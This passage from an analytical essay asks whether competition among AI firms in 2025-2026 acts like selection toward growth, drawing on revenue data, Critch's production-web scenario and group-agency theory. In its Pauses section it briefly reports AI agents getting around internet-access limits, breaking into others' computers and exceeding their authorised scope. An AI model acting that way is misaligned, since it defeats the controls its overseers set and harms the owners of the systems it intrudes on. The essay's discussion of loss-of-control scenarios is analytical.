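The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training, so the trade-off looks more consistent than it was. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often. One version of Qwen misrepresented products 57 per cent more often but gained only 0.08 points. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. So the audience did not always reward deception, and models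 sometimes became more deceptive without it helping them win. The trained Llama was also more persuasive to real people, who preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

This training keeps the same model but changes how it writes messages, much as a company rewrites its sales script after seeing which pitch works. One could still call it selection among messages, since it discards losing messages and keeps winning ones. In an industry, the equivalent would be change within firms, which can happen without any firm failing. The training is therefore a better guide than the arithmetic market to an industry where leading firms rarely disappear. Change within firms may also be easier to reverse, since a company that changed its script can change it back.

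### Two companies' market shares

Market share has shifted between OpenAI and Anthropic in the kind of way that the claim about AI firms predicts. The two are usually compared by annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent sales projected over a year. At the end of 2025 it was about $20 billion for OpenAI, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and about $9 billion for Anthropic, according to the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026. By August 2026 *The Business Times* was reporting more than $40 billion for OpenAI, and Reuters more than $65 billion for Anthropic.

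OpenAI's revenue had doubled, Anthropic's had grown 7.2-fold, and their combined revenue had grown 3.6-fold. By the rule for market shares, Anthropic's new share of the combined revenue is 31 per cent × 7.2 / 3.6, or 62 per cent.

At the end of September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's run rate at almost $70 billion. Anthropic had reached $65 billion in July, so this would have cut its share to 48 per cent. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the report and gave OpenAI's own figure of $50 billion. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas for some partner sales OpenAI records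 only its own part.

Another explanation of the mistake is that investors added 70 per cent growth to the $40 billion from August, as Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports. That makes $68 billion, which CNBC also reported, although according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), CNBC's source said it counted gross sales through partners. If investors reached $70 billion this way, the figure is of little use for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic on equal terms.

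Later figures allow several versions of the same calculation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $20bn | $9bn | 31% |
| Run rate, July and August 2026 | $40bn | $65bn | 62% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7bn | $11.5bn | 63% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | $17bn | 63% |
| Run rate, October and November 2026 | $50bn | $81bn | 62% |
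| The same, with OpenAI restated at $70bn | $70bn | $81bn | 54% |

The third-quarter revenues come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the second-quarter revenues are calculated from the growth rates in that article. Anthropic's latest run rate comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which took it from a filing with the American securities regulator. OpenAI's run rate comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

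Anthropic gained on OpenAI over the year under any of these choices. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in nearly $3 for every $1 Anthropic took in during 2025, so Anthropic had little more than a quarter of their combined revenue. But the shift had stopped by the summer. In the third quarter, Anthropic grew by about 47 per cent and OpenAI by nearly 50. Extending the trend from December to August would have predicted that OpenAI would be almost gone by the following year.

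OpenAI and Anthropic are also only part of the industry. Google and Meta earn most of their money from other things, so nobody can work out their AI revenue from their accounts in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic could both have lost share to them.

### Too many possible traits

With only two firms, every difference between them correlates perfectly with growth. Most reports credit the growth of Anthropic, the faster grower, to its popular coding tool, Claude Code. But Anthropic also records its cloud sales in full, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that its founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they worried that OpenAI was not developing AI safely. The share calculation alone can't show which of these differences, if any, the market rewards.

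If the trait is keenness to grow, spending relative to income might measure it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109 per cent in the third quarter, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 11 per cent, so it spent about 89 cents per dollar. By this measure OpenAI was keener to grow, but it lost share over the year, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

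I wouldn't put much weight on that either, if only because spending has other causes.

Only 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, but OpenAI has to run computers for all of them. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, eleven times its annual run rate. Nearly all of this is for computing, and the company expects to incur about half of it by the end of 2030.

### Who pays for the losses

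OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, even before $2.6 billion in share awards to staff. Under Alchian's criterion for survival, positive realised profits, the company would have failed long ago. It survives through what Friedman called the addition of resources from outside. It raised $122 billion in March and another $15 billion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The March money alone would cover eleven quarters of such losses.

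Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that it raised a further $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. All six sell chips or computing power. Such investors gain as both shareholders and suppliers from a developer that wants more computers, so they have a reason to prefer developers that want many.

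Of the evidence about these companies, funding is the closest to selection between firms, because investors decide which developers can expand. But investors' valuations have changed quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, and that after share prices fell in November some were considering $1.1 trillion. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and raised half that amount at $1.25 trillion. Both firms still received very large sums. To show that investors select for a drive to grow, a researcher would need to know which developers they turned down, and whether those were less ambitious or just less promising.

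### Spending plans and a dropped pledge

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. These increases are strong evidence of pressure to expand but weak evidence of selection, because they all happened within the same four companies. They could reflect customer demand, fear of rivals or the ambitions of a few executives, and the total is not enough to tell which.

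Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed its safety policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). This too was a change within a firm, not the replacement of one firm by another. But the condition about competitors makes this the clearest case of rivalry shaping a company's rules, which Andersen and Holm would call an indirect influence of selection. A company can give up a restraint because it expects to lose market share, before it has lost any. Anthropic was not losing ground at the time, and its revenue that quarter, about $4.7 billion, was higher than in the whole of 2025.

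Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since spoken differently. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes an essay he published in September urging the industry to slow down. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would train and release new systems only as fast as it could make sure they were safe, whatever the business pressure. His statement, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes at length, makes no exception for competitors who are close behind. It is evidence of what Amodei says he intends. If a rival draws level, the February policy and the November promise could require opposite things, and what Anthropic does then will be better evidence than either.

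### Pauses

Several companies did hold back in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had taken a two-week break from the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In another incident on 20 September, an agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

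These decisions count against the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes restraint impossible. They were changes within firms, made by people who could have decided otherwise. But they were brief or limited in scope, and the ones at OpenAI followed embarrassing failures. A company that stops after its agents have broken into somebody else's computers may be protecting its reputation, which is compatible with a strong drive to grow.

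In a weaker version of the argument, firms can hold back but lose share when they do. OpenAI's autumn might look like an example, because its run rate stopped growing just as it shelved its new model. In October it told investors to expect a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, but at the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. Its results for the quarter were running nearly 20 per cent below its projections.

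The timing is weak evidence. OpenAI did release two other models from the same family, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and charged half as much for Terra as for two of its other models. Lower prices can hold revenue down even when customers use more. The projections may also have been too high. In the third quarter, which included the August pause, OpenAI's revenue had grown by nearly half. That growth is not much evidence of the long-run cost of pausing, because customers were paying for models whose training had already finished.

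Experts take the pressure seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, they put five risks above 10 per cent, and competition was not one of them, so they seem to have thought that people could restrain it. These are opinions about how much harm a race might do, and the researchers did not ask whether selection or deliberate choice drives it.

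### Few firms and fewer exits

Luck is hard to rule out when there are only a few firms. Suppose that half the firms in an industry are keen on growth and half are cautious, and that every keen firm outgrows every cautious one. With two firms, luck alone would produce this result half the time. With four firms it would happen one time in 6, with six firms one time in 20, and with twelve firms one time in 924. A dozen leading developers could therefore be enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, but only if they divided clearly into keen and cautious, and they don't, because nearly all of them want more chips.

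Exits are even rarer. A run of the token market had about fifty replacements in a population of twenty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all stayed in the AI business through 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion on the stock market in June. An AI developer that joins a richer company may have more money to expand, so even this exit did not remove a developer that was trying to grow.

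## Judging whether a system of AI firms resembles one agent

The AI industry kept expanding in 2026 while individual developers merged, paused and lost ground to one another. A process can be hard to stop even if nobody is in charge of it and it has no goal, so this steady growth is not enough to show that the industry is a single agent that wants to grow.

### A walk to a restaurant

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) named such processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His everyday example of a RAAP is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because people change places on the way, and whoever is in front does most of the navigating. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out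 of going than to talk one person out of it.

The walkers share a plan, but the companies in an industry may not. Critch's main case is the "production web", a story about companies without one. In the first version, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone can see that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

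Critch retells the story with different details:

- Software replaces the engineers before it replaces the managers.
- Banks automate themselves to keep up, instead of losing the companies' business to digital currencies. Countries that loosen their rules to attract the companies boom, and stricter countries follow or fall behind.
- Automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency go through the whole process much faster, and are covering the Earth with factories early in the second year.

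People lose control in every version, no matter who takes each step. Critch explains this by saying that competitive pressure works as a control loop. A company that automates slowly loses business and must either automate or shrink, and either way more of the economy ends up automated. Nobody set a target for the economy, as someone does for a thermostat.

Critch advises against treating these processes as agents. For readers who want to anyway, he suggests a loose definition that requires the process to run across several agents and tend to continue when someone interferes with one of them. The coffee market would qualify, so the definition doesn't help much in judging whether a system of AI firms resembles one agent.

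One reader of Critch's post objected that his stories assume the economy nearly always adopts the most efficient method, when in fact big companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. The studies of ordinary industries support this objection, since more productive firms gained little ground on their rivals from year to year. A weak loop might eventually have the same result, but people would have more time to notice and interrupt it.

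### Whether a firm can compete and still serve its owners

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), told Critch that competition doesn't explain why the companies turn against their owners. He argued that a fully automated company that served its shareholders would make the same trades and produce just as much, and would differ only in what it did with the proceeds. If its shareholders were running out of food and oxygen, its AI managers would work on supplying them. He therefore thought the scenario was dangerous only to the extent that the individual AI systems failed to do what their owners wanted.

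Critch answered by describing a board whose AI chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the directors. The checks slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to go ahead without asking. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Every AI follows instructions, but the companies drift away from what people value because the boards never agreed on a limit. Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants was a central example of bad alignment.

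They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by spending money on people. Christiano imagined that the average saver puts aside 99 per cent of its income and a more generous one puts aside 95. He estimated that the generous saver's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, as in the three-firm market, the share falls by only 31 per cent, which strengthens his point. But the result depends on the small gap between the two saving rates. If the rates were 90 and 70 per cent, the generous saver's share would fall by 87 per cent.

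Carl Shulman, who joined the exchange, pointed out that a handful of governments have authority over most of the world's big companies. He expected those governments to force a slowdown if AI advisers they could trust warned them of human extinction. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures were personal estimates that he didn't derive from data.

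Christiano seems right that competition alone gives a firm no reason to betray its shareholders. But his argument is much less reassuring for people who own few or no shares in AI companies, which is most people. A company can serve its owners faithfully while polluting a river that other people drink from.

### What makes a group an agent

Some groups really are agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit and gives three conditions for being an intentional agent:

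- It has states that represent how things are.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be.
- It can act on its surroundings to get what it wants, in line with what it believes.

A typical AI company meets all three conditions. Its accounts and sales forecasts represent its situation, its budgets and targets represent what it is trying to achieve, and its officers can hire people and build data centres in its name. Its members may disagree about all of this, but List still considers the company an agent as long as nobody can properly explain its behaviour without treating it as one.

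Meeting these conditions takes organisation. Suppose three directors agree to expand only if demand will grow and chips will be available. One expects both, one expects only the demand, and one expects only the chips. Each prediction has majority support, but two of the three directors vote against expanding. A company needs a procedure for turning such votes into a consistent policy, such as letting the chief executive decide.

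AI companies as a set have no such procedure. They can all see from market prices when chips are scarce, so prices are a little like a shared representation. But the set has no budget or target, and nobody can sign a contract on its behalf. List does not count the pedestrians on a street as an agent, because they are unorganised, or workers on strike, because people can act together and still be separate agents. AI companies are at most like the strikers.

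Treating the industry as an agent also leads to bad predictions. An agent that wanted the industry to grow would send scarce chips to whichever company could expand most with them. Real companies instead bid against one another for chips and hoard them. Paternotte (2020) describes a similar choice in evolutionary biology, between treating nature as the maximiser and treating individual organisms as maximisers. For AI, the evidence favours attributing goals to individual companies rather than to the industry.

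### What selection cannot do

Selection prepared the wood thrush for winters like past ones, but it cannot prepare a population for something new. If a law will ban a business practice in 2028, a manager who reads the news can drop the practice in 2027. Until it takes effect, the ban can't remove the firms that keep the practice.

Individuals can evolve to accept a loss now for a gain later. A squirrel that buries a nut gives up a meal, but selection favoured the habit because squirrels that buried nuts were better fed in winter. But selection generally can't take a population through a stage in which it does worse, because it removes the individuals that change first. Alchian's near-sighted grasshopper is stuck on its rock for the same reason. A company, however, can lose money for five years while it designs a new chip, if its directors expect the chip to pay off and someone will fund them.

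Selection also cannot plan against an opponent by anticipating its moves, as an intelligent agent would. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists a certain drug, and one in 100 million resists another. If the mutations are independent, only one in 10 million billion resists both, and an infection usually has far fewer cells than that. A doctor who gives both drugs together can therefore often cure an infection that would have evolved resistance to each drug in turn.

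Selection also rarely produces restraint for the common good. *The Meaning of Death*, an article about parasites whose cells kill themselves, explains that natural selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperation. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a vessel with a steady flow of fresh food, mostly protein that the cells had to digest with enzymes they released. Populations of only enzyme producers stayed dense. Cells that made no enzyme could live off the protein their neighbours digested, and their spread made the whole population collapse.

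Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population adapts in a way that threatens its own survival. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, it occurs in many ecological models but has received little empirical study. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a tumour in which some cells burn sugar wastefully and produce lactic acid. The tumour grows at first, but once these cells make up about 10 per cent of it, the acid kills cells faster than they can divide. This threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the model.

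### An industry that selection shrinks

The usual explanation of such collapses is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* points out that this approach had not provided a rigorous mathematical analysis of the population collapse itself. Population size also matters for an industry.

Suppose an industry depends on public trust, and trust depends on how many of its firms test their products carefully. If careful firms hold a share *x* of the capital, they grow by 30*x* − 20 per cent a year. Careless firms save the cost of testing and grow 10 percentage points faster. An industry of only careful firms would grow by 10 per cent a year, and one of only careless firms would shrink by 10 per cent.

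| Year | Careful firms' share | Careful firms' growth that year | Careless firms' growth that year | Industry's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +7.0% | +17.0% | $100bn |
| 10 | 78% | +3.5% | +13.5% | $198bn |
| 24 | 49% | −5.3% | +4.7% | $307bn |
| 40 | 15% | −15.5% | −5.5% | $166bn |
| 50 | 5% | −18.4% | −8.4% | $72bn |

An observer could miss the harm done by careless firms for the first 24 years, because the industry is still growing. If every firm had been careful, the industry would have had $985 billion by then. Careless firms gain share every year, even when they are shrinking, because careful firms shrink faster. A single owner of the whole industry would have made every firm test its products. The industry has no such owner, so selection keeps favouring careless firms even as the industry declines.

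### What could make the firms act as one

If all the AI companies merged, the merged company could meet List's conditions as well as any company does. But it would be an agent because people had organised it as one, and selection would have no rival companies left to act on. Competition authorities would also probably try to block the merger.

Common owners are a weaker link between firms. The three largest fund managers together hold about a fifth of the shares in a typical large American company. An investor who owns part of several rivals gains little when one takes customers from another. Some economists therefore expect common owners to prefer higher prices and less investment, which would slow expansion. Others doubt that the owners' preferences reach the people who set prices.

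Joint lobbying doesn't make the companies one agent either. A trade association with its own staff and budget could be an agent, but a small one that can act only where its members agree. Companies that all oppose a tax on computing power may still want opposite rules on open models.

The industry could become more unified if most companies let copies of the same AI model decide what to buy and build, because their decisions would become more alike. But similar decisions aren't necessarily coordinated. A thousand drivers who follow the same navigation app can all end up in the same traffic jam. To act as one agent, the copies would have to communicate, and let one company lose when that benefited the group as a whole. The agent would then be the AI system, acting through the companies.

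Selection between groups of firms can favour restraint even when selection within each group works against it. Harré writes the Price equation with separate terms for the two, and argues that rules inside an organisation affect the balance between them. Suppose two countries each have an AI industry worth $100 billion that follows the growth rule in the trust example. Careful firms hold 90 per cent of one industry and 10 per cent of the other. After a year, the mostly careful industry has grown to $108 billion and the other has shrunk to $92 billion. The careful firms' share has fallen within both countries, to 89.2 and 9.0 per cent, but their share of the two industries combined has risen from 50 to 52.3 per cent. Selection between countries added 3.2 percentage points to the combined share, and selection within them subtracted 0.9.

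This works only if an accident in one country makes customers distrust that country's firms but not firms elsewhere. If it frightened customers everywhere, the careful country would have no advantage. Selection inside the careful country would also keep reducing the share of careful firms until the advantage was gone. Selection between countries could at most make national industries more unified. The world's AI industry as a whole has no rival industries, so selection between groups cannot make it into a unit.

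### Companies that could have offspring

Independent living things have combined into larger ones several times. For example, genes joined in chromosomes, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls these events transitions in individuality, in which independent units become parts of a new unit and share its reproductive fate. The parts lose much of their autonomy. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls them.

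Rainey asks whether people and AI could combine in this way, and considers three routes:

- AI systems that never reproduce could change which people do well, as long-lasting infrastructure does.
- AI systems that copy themselves could form partnerships with people, much as separate species sometimes do.
- Children could inherit AI systems from their parents, including what the systems had learned.

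Unlike the infrastructure route, the other two routes could give the combination of people and AI offspring of its own, and natural selection could then act on the combination as a unit.

Rainey thinks businesses might make such a transition easier if AI gave them a way to reproduce. AI systems might come to contain a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions. Someone could then copy those systems to a new place and hire people to work with them. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition could favour companies that were good at producing others like themselves. Employees might then keep their jobs only if they did what the AI's routines required. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, necessary but subordinate, and that having created the AI would not protect them.

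Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Companies rarely replicate today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure are expensive, but AI agents could make both much cheaper. A company that failed to acquire enough resources could not replicate, so selection would favour companies that acquired them.

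If this happened, it would remove two of the main weaknesses in the evolutionary argument about firms: inaccurate copying and too few generations. Each company would become more like an organism, but the industry would not, because one AI company often gains from another's failure, whereas an animal's cells mostly succeed or fail together. Rainey calls his analysis of people and AI speculative, and Schönfeldt's results are preliminary.

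### Prevailing without a plan

A party has a strategic advantage if it can prevail over all others even when they resist. An industry without a planner might still leave people in a position they couldn't escape, even though it isn't a party.

Antibiotic resistance shows how that could happen. Bacteria have made some drugs nearly useless without any plan, because many doctors, patients and farmers gained from using the drugs and nobody could stop the overuse. Similarly, in the production web, any company or country that held back alone would fall behind. The web would have no leader to arrest or negotiate with. Unlike selection, the companies would also do some planning. If a government proposed to tax computing power, each company could fight the tax for its own reasons, and together they might defeat it without a common strategy.

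On the other hand, an industry without a planner can't wait for the right moment, hide its intentions or offer a deal. Governments can do all of this and also exploit rivalries between companies. For example, they could give contracts only to companies that accept a limit on expansion, and the remaining companies would have no coordinated response. The people who own and run AI companies also want to survive. And if the rewards changed, the industry's direction could change with them, whereas an agent that wanted growth would try to prevent such a change.

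The case against seems stronger as long as the main governments can act together. If they can't, people could permanently lose control without anyone else gaining the power they lost or a strategic advantage. A single company far larger than its rivals is more worrying in this respect, because it could be a group agent, able to plan, wait, and use a strategic advantage if it gained one. Selection can't use such an advantage itself, but it might help put a company in a position to do so.

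### Removing a firm or changing the rewards

Critch ties the remedy for the production web to the cause of the trouble. If the agents cause it, the natural remedy is to give each of them strong preferences against human extinction. If competitive pressure causes it, the remedy is to reduce that pressure and find more cooperative ways of dealing with rivals. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

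The trust example shows why removing firms may not be enough. Suppose a government closes every careless firm at the start. The industry then grows by 10 per cent a year, but if a firm with 1 per cent of the capital later stops testing its products, careless firms will be back at 10 per cent of the industry in about 27 years. A yearly charge of 12 per cent on careless firms' capital would make them grow 2 points slower than careful firms, whatever their share, so a new careless firm would lose ground from the start. A charge of 8 per cent would only slow their advance, because they would still grow 2 points faster.

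Removing one company matters more in an industry with about a dozen leading developers than in one with thousands. It could delay a particular project or stop that company from gaining a strategic advantage. But rivals would probably hire its staff, buy its computers and take over its customers.

Liability changes the rewards by making companies pay for the harm they do, so a company can still expand if it does it safely. It works badly for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company with $10 billion of assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance could close much of this gap if insurers could estimate the risk.

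A tax can slow expansion directly. In the earlier example of firms competing for chips, aggressive buyers grew 6 points faster than cautious ones while they were rare, and settled at 60 per cent of the industry. A tax on chips that cut the aggressive buyers' growth by 3 points relative to cautious firms would halve their share to 30 per cent. It would also raise costs for useful work such as medical research.

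If an agreed limit slows every company about equally, none falls behind by obeying it. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in 2026, risks losing customers to its rivals. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce, so governments would usually have to set the limit. They could check large data centres more easily than managers' intentions. A limit could fail if countries loosened their rules to attract companies, as in Critch's story. Since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, an agreement between those two governments would cover nearly all of them, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.
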